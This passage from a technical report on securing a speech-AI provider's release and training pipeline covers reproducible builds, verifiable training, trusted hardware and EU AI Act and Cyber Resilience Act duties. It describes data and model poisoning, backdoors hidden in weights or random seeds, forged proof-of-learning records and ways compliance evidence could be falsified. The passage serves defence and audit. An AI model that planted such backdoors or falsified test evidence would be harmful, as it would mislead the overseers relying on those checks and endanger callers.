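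A user can also refuse any package that independent rebuilders haven't confirmed. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, describes a demonstration in which a Debian machine queries two rebuilders before each installation and rejects a package if any of its dependencies isn't reproducible. This rule would still block some packages on a typical system. On an example machine in Levsen's talk, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible.

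### Malicious source and the xz backdoor

Rebuilding can't reveal malicious source code, because every honest rebuilder reproduces the same malicious program. The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools on most Linux systems, shows that even deciding what counts as the source can be difficult.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz Utils. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and earned the right to publish its releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers.

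The harmful code in xz was in the public repository, disguised as test files that did nothing by themselves. The instructions that activated it during a build were only in the release archive, the compressed bundle of source code that distributions download, so only builds from the archive could contain the backdoor. Comparing independent rebuilds would not have revealed it if they all started from the archive, because they would have produced the same malicious file.

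Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions, but reviewers could easily have overlooked them. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) explains that archives usually differ from repositories for innocent reasons, mostly because developers add generated files and copies of other projects' code. It suggests either building only from archives that match their repositories or publishing a recipe that lets anyone recreate the archive from the repository. Debian's debaudit service now compares Debian source packages with the original projects or their repositories.

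The file of labelled calls is one of the provider's equivalents of the release archive. If someone has tampered with it, a second pipeline that starts from the same file will reproduce the tampering, so comparing the two builds won't reveal it. The provider has to compare the file with the dispatchers' original labels.

### Why a second training run gives different weights

A digest comparison requires every bit to match, but training rarely repeats that exactly. The main reason is rounding, which Chen and colleagues used in their compiler backdoor. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and let a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4.

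- (a + b) + c: 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again also gives 100.
- a + (b + c): 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Training involves an enormous number of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adds that memory delays can also change the order of operations. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so tiny differences accumulate. Srivastava and colleagues found that training on different types of GPU produced different models even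 with the same software, data order and random seed.

An auditor who repeats the provider's training on another type of GPU will therefore get a different digest even if nobody has tampered with anything. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch whether rounding or 250 poisoned calls caused it. The rerun also costs about as much as the original, so most outside auditors of very large models can't afford it.

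### Replaying parts of the training

Researchers first tried to avoid both problems by checking only parts of the run and allowing for small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which data led from each saved version to the next. A verifier replays some of these stretches and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues argued that a forger who had only the final model would find it hard to work backwards to a plausible history.

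Attackers can exploit the allowance for small differences. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records that passed verification with much less work than honest ones take. They adjusted data points until a training step on them appeared to produce whatever weights they wanted. Srivastava and colleagues cite later works for further forgeries, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Proof-of-learning was designed mainly to prove who owns a model, and a provider shouldn't rely on it to rule out a backdoor.

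Srivastava and colleagues removed the allowance by making the auditor's run match exactly. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer of the network, which removes most hardware differences. Occasionally two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 2.4999 and 2.5001, which would round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

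Both sides also store digests of the weights at regular checkpoints. If their final digests differ, they compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the stretch of training where the runs diverged.

Srivastava and colleagues' method produced identical weights on three types of GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with the method, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run and needs all the data. They didn't test training spread across several machines, which larger models need.

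### Larger models in 2026

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended exact replay to a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 48 GPUs. Their employer, Gensyn, wrote a library that performs every sum in a fixed order on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. They published the data, the training code and a digest for every training step, so anyone can replay a step on a single machine and check that the result matches exactly.

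The run also generated all its random numbers from one published seed. That nearly rules out the attack Goldwasser and colleagues described, in which a trainer hides a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers.

Training that could be replayed exactly ran five to seven times slower than training with standard software, and the finished model did worse on most benchmarks than a similar one trained on ten times as much text. Replaying the whole run on one of the original GPUs would take about 3.7 years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers share the 80,957 steps. The volunteers would need to cover nearly all of them, because a single step holds more than 1,000 text sequences and an attacker could put 250 poisoned documents into one step. Even if the attacker had altered ten steps, replaying a random 1% would have only a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance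 would require replaying about 26%.

The volunteers also depend on Gensyn's library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. This raises Thompson's problem again, because a fault hidden in the library could affect the original run and every replay in the same way.

Other researchers have reduced the computation these checks need by accepting weaker guarantees. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a quick fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays randomly chosen steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%. But the fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and assumes the trainer can't forge its output. Researchers have broken most published designs for such programs, so an intruder with full control of the training machine might be able to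 forge the output.

*OVIG* (2026) again tolerates small differences between types of hardware, but in the gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the weights. Proof-of-Learning's history is a reason to wait until OVIG has faced determined attacks before relying on it. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead aims to reproduce a GPU's rounding behaviour on an ordinary processor, so that an auditor wouldn't need the same GPU.

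Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid replay by letting a trainer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step for a model with about 10 million parameters. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second for a model of that size. The provider's 3 GB speech model might have 1.5 billion parameters. If the 2025 system's proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving 10,000 training steps could take up to 17 days, which is too slow for a model that the provider retrains every month.

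### Builds inside trusted hardware

A control room couldn't repeat the provider's build or training, because the provider won't hand over its code or its recordings of emergency calls. Trusted hardware offers a way to check them without repeating them. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or alter, then sign a statement of what ran there.

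Hugenroth and colleagues introduced attestable builds on this basis in 2025. *Kettle* (2026) describes an earlier design of this kind. A small program in the protected area records the digest of the source code before the build starts. It then runs the build in a sandbox, so malicious build code can't change the record, and afterwards adds the digest of the finished file. The hardware signs the result. In Hugenroth and colleagues' tests, this added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds 14% longer.

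A customer only has to check the signature and the digests, so the code can stay private. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), for example, the verifier sees digests of the source and the build settings but never the source or the finished program. Some recent GPUs also have protected areas, so the provider could in principle get a similar statement for its monthly training without repeating the run.

The customer then has to trust the hardware maker instead of the pipeline. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this security is lost if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, because the attacker could then sign false statements. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from up-to-date Intel servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server's memory, which someone who has only stolen an access token,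 like LiteLLM's attacker, doesn't have. Trusted hardware would therefore still considerably hinder most of the attackers described above.

The statement also covers only the inputs and outputs. If one of the inputs was a poisoned dependency, the hardware will sign an accurate record of a malicious build.

### What the provider can repeat today

The provider can check most of its pipeline without any of the experimental methods by running a second, smaller pipeline with a different hosting company and comparing the results.

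| Step | Can the provider repeat it exactly? | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | usually, after removing timestamps and folder names | digests of the images |
| Conversion and simple 8-bit quantisation | probably, with the same software versions | digests of the converted weights |
| Evaluation | nearly, although scores may differ in the last digits | which calls fall above and below the cut-off |
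| Monthly fine-tuning | probably, on the same type of GPU with the same settings | digests of the trained weights |
| Original training of the base speech model | no | the publisher's digest and signature |

Reproducible Builds reports that DevGuard, a software security project, builds its container images on both GitHub and a German government platform and checks that the digests match.

Simple quantisation should be repeatable because it rounds each weight separately. It often scales a group of weights by the largest one, which is the same whatever order the computer reads them in. More complex methods that adjust the weights using sample data could have the same problem as training. Repeating the conversion would reveal if someone had swapped or edited the weights between training and packaging.

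To check the evaluation, the second pipeline should test the finished image on its own copy of the 20,000 calls. Rounding might change the result for one or two calls very close to the cut-off. If the first pipeline reported eight missed emergencies and the second found 40, rounding would not explain the difference.

The fine-tuning is worth repeating too. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a run on the same type of GPU, and fine-tuning a mid-sized model is fairly cheap. If the provider rents eight GPUs for a day at $3 an hour each, a second run each month costs about $600. However, a second hosting company would hold sensitive recordings, so the provider would have to protect them there as well. If the digests don't match, the second model is still useful, because some backdoor scanners need a similar clean model for comparison.

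As with the gates, a shared weakness would remove much of the benefit of a second pipeline. If each pipeline has a 1% chance of being taken over and the takeovers are independent, the chance that an attacker controls both is 1 in 10,000. If one takeover in ten affects both, perhaps because the same engineer's token works on each, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. The second pipeline should therefore have its own accounts, administrators and signing key, and each control room's server should install an image only if both pipelines have signed the same digest.

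## What do the law and safety standards require of the pipeline?

The EU's AI Act regulates the finished system and the organisation that sells it. It doesn't use the term CI/CD, and no EU law requires the emergency-call provider to run a second pipeline. But the provider can't meet several of its duties under the Act unless the pipeline works as documented. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, comes closer to regulating the pipeline itself. Safety standards for cars and aircraft have long covered the tools used to build a product, though they were designed to address mistakes rather than attacks.

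### What the AI Act's wording covers

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the emergency-call tool, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Sources give different dates for the regulation's adoption. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the official text, published on 24 July, records votes by Parliament on 16 June and by the Council on 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives 8 July as the date of signature.

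The table separates what the Act requires from what a provider can reasonably infer about its pipeline. Most of the wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, and from *Annex IV* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Article | What the text requires | What a provider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | testing before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance | nobody may adjust a gate after seeing the score |
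| 11 and Annex IV | an up-to-date technical file, including third-party tools, software versions, the origin of the data, cybersecurity measures and signed test reports | each report has to match the version that was released |
| 12 | a system that automatically records events | the installed tool should log which version is running |
| 15(5) | resistance to outsiders who try to alter the system, including by poisoning data or pre-trained components | the provider has to control who can change the calls and the base model |
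| 17 | written procedures for design control, testing, data, modifications and records | the workflow file and approval rules should match those procedures |
| 43(4) | a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | monthly retraining has to follow a plan made beforehand |
| 72 | monitoring of the system's performance throughout its life | the provider has to know which version each control room used |

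Annex IV comes closest to describing what a pipeline produces. It requires the technical file to contain "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". It doesn't require the signatures to be cryptographic or the reports to identify the tested file by its digest. A signed PDF about "version 4.2" would probably satisfy the wording, even if the pipeline had shipped a different file under that name.

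Article 15(5) lists data poisoning and model poisoning, so it clearly covers an attacker who adds false calls to the training data or tampers with the base speech model. It is less clear whether it covers someone who uses a stolen token to swap the weights after testing. The article concerns outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities", and a lawyer could argue that the release pipeline isn't part of the system. Recital 76 weakens that argument because it includes the underlying IT infrastructure in what providers should consider, though recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties by themselves. A dishonest employee is a harder case, since the article refers only to "unauthorised third parties".

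The company does not need an outside check of any of this before it sells the emergency-call tool. Under Article 43(2), providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves. Only some biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. However, the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI requires the provider to verify that its development process matches its technical documentation. If the documentation lists five gates and the pipeline runs four, the provider has failed that step, whether or not an attacker was involved.

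### Does Article 12 cover pipeline logs?

Some compliance advice extends Article 12's logging to parts of the pipeline. For example, aai-institute's engineering guide *Record keeping* suggests also logging missed targets in MLOps, the practice of building and running machine learning systems.

The wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives little support for a duty to log the pipeline. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" so that people can trace how it functions. The article's detailed list, which applies to remote biometric identification, includes the start and end of each use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. All of these happen while someone is using the system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, also describes events the system captures during operation.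 *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs are insufficient, but it proposes adding a record of how people and the AI work together.

The logs must help to identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, such as a new release. This is the best argument for the broad reading, but the installed tool can meet the requirement without the runner's logs by recording when it received a new version and that version's digest.

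The distinction affects how long a provider must keep its records. Under Article 19, providers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Test logs belong to the technical documentation, which Article 18 requires providers to keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. A provider that treated its test logs as Article 12 logs might delete them nine and a half years too early. GitHub's default 90-day retention period for workflow logs is also far too short.

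### When retraining needs a new assessment

A change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The emergency-call provider can therefore describe its monthly retraining in that assessment. The plan might allow new labelled calls each month but keep the base model, training script and gates the same. A release that follows the plan needs no new assessment, but switching to a different base model would probably require one.

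Under Article 43(4), changes to systems that "continue to learn" after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Lawyers could dispute whether this rule applies to the emergency-call model, because it learns in the provider's pipeline and not in the control rooms. But the general definition of a substantial modification leads to much the same result.

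A provider can rely on the exemption only if it can rely on the pipeline. If someone disables the missed-urgent-calls gate and the new model misses 40 out of 1,000 emergencies, the release departs from the plan and falls short of the documented performance. It would then probably need a new assessment, but the provider wouldn't know that. The Act doesn't discuss this case, so this is an inference from the definition.

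The same question affects systems already in use. A provider that sells its first copy before December 2027 doesn't have to comply until it significantly changes the design, which under recital 177 is equivalent to a substantial modification. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Many control rooms are public bodies, so the emergency-call provider couldn't rely on the exemption after that date.

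Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance after release. The 2026 amendment replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish as part of its guidance by 2 September 2027. Monitoring can reveal tampering, but the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. A tampered model that staff catch before it harms anyone might not count as a serious incident, but the provider would still have to correct or withdraw it immediately under Article 20.

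### The missing cybersecurity standard

The Act's general requirement is "appropriate" cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to clarify this. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers can also comply in other ways, but they have to explain how.

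The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard sets out how a provider should define, run and maintain a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Some sources therefore date its publication to July and others to October.

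The Act is not entirely clear on whether following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the duty to have a quality management system. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but that duty is in Section 3. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, so legislators evidently meant to cover the duty.

The cybersecurity standard, which matters most for the pipeline, was still in development in October, as were all the others. Until it is available, the emergency-call provider has to describe its own security measures in the technical file and list any other standards it used. On 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for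 AI*, 2026).

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including the emergency-call tool. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, even for products already on the market.

Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. An incident is severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product or a user's systems, or weaken the product's protection of important data or functions. Recital 68 gives an example that closely matches a CI/CD pipeline compromise: an attacker has inserted malicious code into the channel through which a manufacturer releases security updates.

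The emergency-call provider would therefore have to report an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October. If its staff learned of the malicious release at 13:00 on 21 October, it would have to send the authorities an early warning by 13:00 on 22 October and a fuller notification by 13:00 on 24 October. A final report would be due within a month of that notification. The theft of release tokens 11 days earlier would probably have been reportable too, as soon as the provider knew about it, because the definition also covers incidents that are capable of introducing malicious code.

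Altered weights are less straightforward, because a file of numbers isn't code in the ordinary sense. But an attacker who could change how the tool ranks calls would threaten an important function, so the other half of the definition should apply. The Cyber Resilience Act is therefore stricter than the AI Act about tampering that the provider discovers early, because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

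The law also requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely and protect programs and configuration from unauthorised changes. Their technical documentation must describe how they produce the product and how they validated that process. They also need a machine-readable bill of materials, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies. If a project has 300 packages, most of them installed only because other packages need them, the required list might name only a few dozen. The law doesn't clearly require the list to include model weights or datasets.

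A provider can also use its compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The European Union's 2026 amendment added Article 42(3) to the AI Act, which refers to a rule in the Cyber Resilience Act. Under that rule, a high-risk system counts as meeting the requirement if the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that law demands, and the declaration of conformity shows that the system reaches the level of protection in Article 15 of the AI Act. The third condition means that a provider can't ignore data poisoning just because its ordinary software is secure. The rule doesn't extend to accuracy, robustness or any other part of the AI Act.

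Standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act are also late. The first European one appeared on 18 November 2026, a little over a year before the Act's main duties begin, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Tools that could corrupt a car

Cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own security rules and are mostly outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in medical devices, but for cars and aircraft the EU will write corresponding requirements into those sectors' own laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

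Engineers in these industries have long worried that a faulty tool could damage a safe design. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, classifies every software tool by its impact and by how likely the development process is to prevent or catch its errors. For impact, a tool is in class TI1 if a malfunction couldn't introduce an error into a safety-related part or hide one, and in TI2 otherwise. For error detection, confidence is high in class TD1, medium in TD2 and lower in TD3. The two classes together determine the tool's confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3.

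Suppose a carmaker uses a converter to quantise a model that recognises pedestrians. The converter's classification depends on how the carmaker uses it, and the error-detection classes in this example are matters of judgement.

| How the carmaker uses the converter | Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| for a research demonstration that never reaches a car | TI1 | not needed | TCL1 |
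| for the car, with every test repeated on the converted model and its outputs compared with the original's | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| for the car, with only a short accuracy test after conversion | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| for the car, with all tests run before conversion | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no further work. At the higher levels, the carmaker has to qualify the tool by collecting evidence that it is reliable enough for this use. The carmaker can show that the tool worked well in earlier projects, evaluate how the developer built it, test it, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools in the most safety-critical parts of a car, ISO 26262 recommends the last two methods over the first two.

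The pipeline service would be a tool too. It can't normally change a model, but it can hide an error by skipping a test and reporting success, which puts it in TI2. If nothing else would reveal the skipped test, the service is also in TD3 and needs qualification at the highest level. Jeon's simple fix of counting the checks that ran would improve error detection and so reduce the qualification needed.

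### Tools that could corrupt an aircraft

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, similarly requires a team to qualify a tool if the team relies on it to replace or shorten a required step and doesn't otherwise verify its output. DO-330, published in 2011, sets out how to do this. The required tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on what the tool does and on the worst effect that a failure of the aircraft software could have.

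| Worst effect of a software failure | The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software | The tool checks software, and its result also justifies skipping other work | The tool only checks software |
|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model converter belongs in the first of the three tool columns because it could put an error directly into the aircraft. An automated test usually belongs in the last, but it moves to the middle one if the team uses its result to drop another check. The emergency-call provider does something like this when its safety lead reads the gates' results instead of listening to a sample of calls. The AI Act requires the provider to document its testing procedures and any third-party tools it used, but not to qualify the test script.

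### From mistakes to attackers

Tool qualification is based on the assumption that tools fail by accident. In the carmaker's second case, the converter needed no qualification because repeating the tests would probably expose a bug. The altered compiler that Clifford and colleagues built would pass those tests, because only one of about 4.8 million spacing patterns triggered its text backdoor. Against a deliberate attack like that, error detection would be poor and the converter would need the highest level of confidence.

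A tool's good track record is also weak evidence that attackers haven't compromised it. Trivy was a respected security scanner when someone took it over, and the malicious version benefited from that reputation. Qualification helps in one way, because it applies to a particular version of a tool in a particular configuration. A team that enforced this by checking the tool's digest would have rejected the altered Trivy. But the team would also have to reassess the tool before installing a genuine security update, which gives it a reason to delay updates.

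Separate security standards deal with deliberate attacks. IEC 62443-4-1, written for industrial control systems, requires protection of the development environment, private keys and file integrity. ISO/SAE 21434, the corresponding standard for cars, requires manufacturers to manage any tool that could affect a vehicle's cybersecurity. Neither replaces tool qualification, because a secure converter can still have a rounding bug.

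Two United Nations regulations make some of this compulsory for new cars in the EU and many other countries. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks. Its list of threats includes stolen signing keys. It also includes software that someone manipulated before the update process began, even though the process itself is intact, as in the SolarWinds attack.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and comes closest to a legal requirement for pipeline integrity. A carmaker needs a certificate for its update management system, valid for up to three years, before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. It must show that:

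- it can identify every software version that affects the vehicle's approval, and hold data for checking that version's integrity
- it protects updates from manipulation before they are sent out
- it protects the update process itself, including the development of the delivery system
- it has suitable processes for testing the software
- it checks whether each update affects the vehicle's approval

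The vehicle must also protect the authenticity and integrity of the updates it receives. The regulation requires "reasonable" protection but doesn't prescribe a method, so an inspector has to judge whether, for example, two approvals from GitHub accounts are enough. Relying on those approvals for a braking system would be hard to defend after what happened to LiteLLM in October.

### Medical devices

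In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must supply a bill of materials and show that they have processes to keep the device "and related systems" secure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves devices, interprets "related systems" to include the manufacturer's update servers.

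The FDA's 2023 cybersecurity guidance, since revised, recommends that applications include a threat model covering the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment and updates, as well as attacks on the device in a hospital. It also recommends controls that let a device verify where its code came from and whether anyone has changed it. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to persuade the FDA that its own approach works just as well.

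Medical regulators also have more developed rules for retraining. An American manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the future changes to an AI model, how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, later versions that follow it don't need a new application. This resembles the AI Act's treatment of planned changes, except that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the emergency-call provider would review its own. In both cases, the permission depends on the pipeline running the steps in the plan.

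### The burden on small providers

These duties overlap, and a small company may have nobody who understands all of them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are more cosmetic than real. The European Union acknowledges in its amendment that compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards were late and governments were slow to prepare.

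*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. For a provider with 30 customers, that would be roughly €800 to €1,350 each. The cost looks affordable for emergency-call software, but it would be a serious obstacle for a start-up with no customers yet. The estimate covers the AI Act's requirements in general, so it doesn't show what a secure pipeline costs.

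The law already lets small and medium-sized companies use simplified forms for their technical documentation and a simpler quality management system, and it sets lower limits on their fines. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. But Article 17 still requires every provider to keep the level of rigour and protection needed for compliance. This is justified because a caller whose heart attack is given low priority is in the same danger whatever the provider's size.

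The objection is much stronger against paperwork than against pipeline controls. Pinning actions to a commit hash, giving jobs short-lived tokens and rejecting files with the wrong digest cost little, and much of the work only has to be done once. A pipeline that records each test and its inputs can also fill in part of the technical file automatically, which should help a small team more than a large one.

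Separating people's responsibilities is harder. A company with three engineers may not have a safety lead independent of the people who write the code, and a rule requiring two approvals can halt releases when one engineer is on holiday. The company could give the second approval device to a contractor or a customer's staff. That would cost more and slow down releases, but neither an attacker with one stolen account nor an engineer in a hurry could then send a new model to every control room alone.

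## How is compliance evidence produced, and how could it be falsified?

A CI/CD pipeline that tests a release can also produce much of the evidence that the AI Act requires. Engineers call this compliance as code. A team writes a legal requirement as a rule that a machine can check. The pipeline records the result of each check and blocks the release if a check fails. This saves work, but the evidence then comes from a system that an attacker would want to control.

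A program called a policy engine checks a file of results, such as "missed urgent calls: 8", against the rules and returns a yes-or-no decision. It doesn't repeat the test, so if the 8 is false, the engine can apply the rule correctly and still return the wrong decision.

When teams rely on people to keep records, the records often have large gaps. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study of 85 open-source machine learning projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged training metrics and rarely kept fairness results.

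### Two designs from 2026

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, and a few related duties, into 43 yes-or-no checks. Fifteen checks, on the origin of the data and the risk register, run before deployment. Another 14, on robustness and biased output, run at the deployment gate, and the last 14, on human oversight and logging, run while the system is in use. Each result goes into a store indexed by article, so an inspector can look up all the results for a given article.

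The Act asks for "appropriate" robustness without giving a number, so the provider has to declare one:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the performance claimed in the technical documentation, the tolerance is the largest acceptable drop, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose the emergency-call provider claims to catch 99.2% of life-threatening calls, tolerates a drop of 0.5 percentage points and accepts a floor of 99%. The threshold is then 99%, or ten missed calls in every 1,000 life-threatening ones. The store keeps all three numbers and their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

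Paul and Nandy tried the checks on an advice chatbot that answers 12,000 queries a day. A manual audit had found eight problems in 72 hours of work. The automated checks found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures. In one case, the company had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing it, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% in six weeks. A comparison of digests flagged the first rebuild. On a second system, which writes marketing text and isn't high-risk, the checks matched all four of the audit's findings. Two systems are a small sample, and the checks depend on Paul and Nandy's reading of the Act.

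The design largely assumes that the pipeline can be trusted. One of the 43 checks requires tamper-evident logs, but none of the tests involved someone altering a rule, skipping a check or supplying false results.

**OSCAL for AI.** Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, adapted OSCAL, a NIST format for security controls and test results that US government cloud suppliers already use. They added 16 fields, including the metric, the threshold, the reason for the threshold and the risk it addresses. Their system has three layers:

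- A policy file lists the controls.
- Seven probes collect evidence while the model trains, including digests of the data and weights and a list of software packages.
- An enforcement engine computes each metric and then logs a failure, warns about it or halts the pipeline, depending on the policy.

The first test case was a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 public records. The first three checks examined the data before training, and the last two examined the model.

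| Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between good and bad credit records | 0.429 | above 0.20 | pass |
| Ratio between the sexes' rates | 0.818 | above 0.80 | pass |
| Ratio between age groups' rates | 0.286 | above 0.50 | fail |
| Accuracy | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | pass |
| Gap between the sexes in the model's decisions | 0.012 | below 0.10 | pass |

The age failure was automatically added to a list of problems to fix. The second result conflicts with the rates that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, which are 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women. The ratio of those rates is 0.787, which would fail. A digest would preserve either figure equally well, and only someone who recalculated the ratio from the data could tell which was right.

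The second test case was a downloaded model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The system produced 37 results for it, split by patients' age and sex. The paper places this model under Annex III, although AI in medical devices normally qualifies as high-risk under Annex I, so a record can have a valid format but the wrong legal category.

This system saves its evidence in a folder on the machine that ran the job. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not mention signing the evidence, and they did not test tampering with it. An intruder on that machine could change the age ratio to 0.6 and replace any digest that no longer matched.

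### From the gate to an inspector's desk

Suppose the missed-urgent-calls gate tests the October release of the emergency-call tool. The test script writes a report showing that the tool missed 8 of 1,000 life-threatening calls, within the limit of 10. The report also contains the digests of the container image, the evaluation set and the script. The test machine signs the report, and a log stores it. The policy engine reads the report with the results of the other automated gates and allows the release to go to the safety lead, who approves it. The report then goes into the technical file.

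Fifteen months later, a control room complains that the tool ranked a stroke as routine. An inspector from the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, asks for the October test results. Standard Intelligence advises providers to set up a read-only account for inspectors in advance, and to check every year that staff can still retrieve a three-year-old record. The test report gives the figure "8 of 1,000", which could be false in four ways.

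| What went wrong | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| The gate didn't run | a separate check that every expected gate produced a result |
| The gate tested a different model | a report tied to the image's digest |
| Someone changed the threshold or the evaluation set | versioned gate definitions that a second person reviews |
| Someone edited or deleted the report later | append-only storage with a hash chain |

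*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) tests safeguards of this kind. It compares three versions of a final gate that reads the other gates' results, by trying to get a release past each version with nine kinds of false, missing or outdated evidence. The version that trusted the pipeline's list of successful jobs stopped one of the nine. A version that also required a signed pass for every compulsory test stopped three. The full version, which also checked who had signed each result and which files it applied to, stopped eight.

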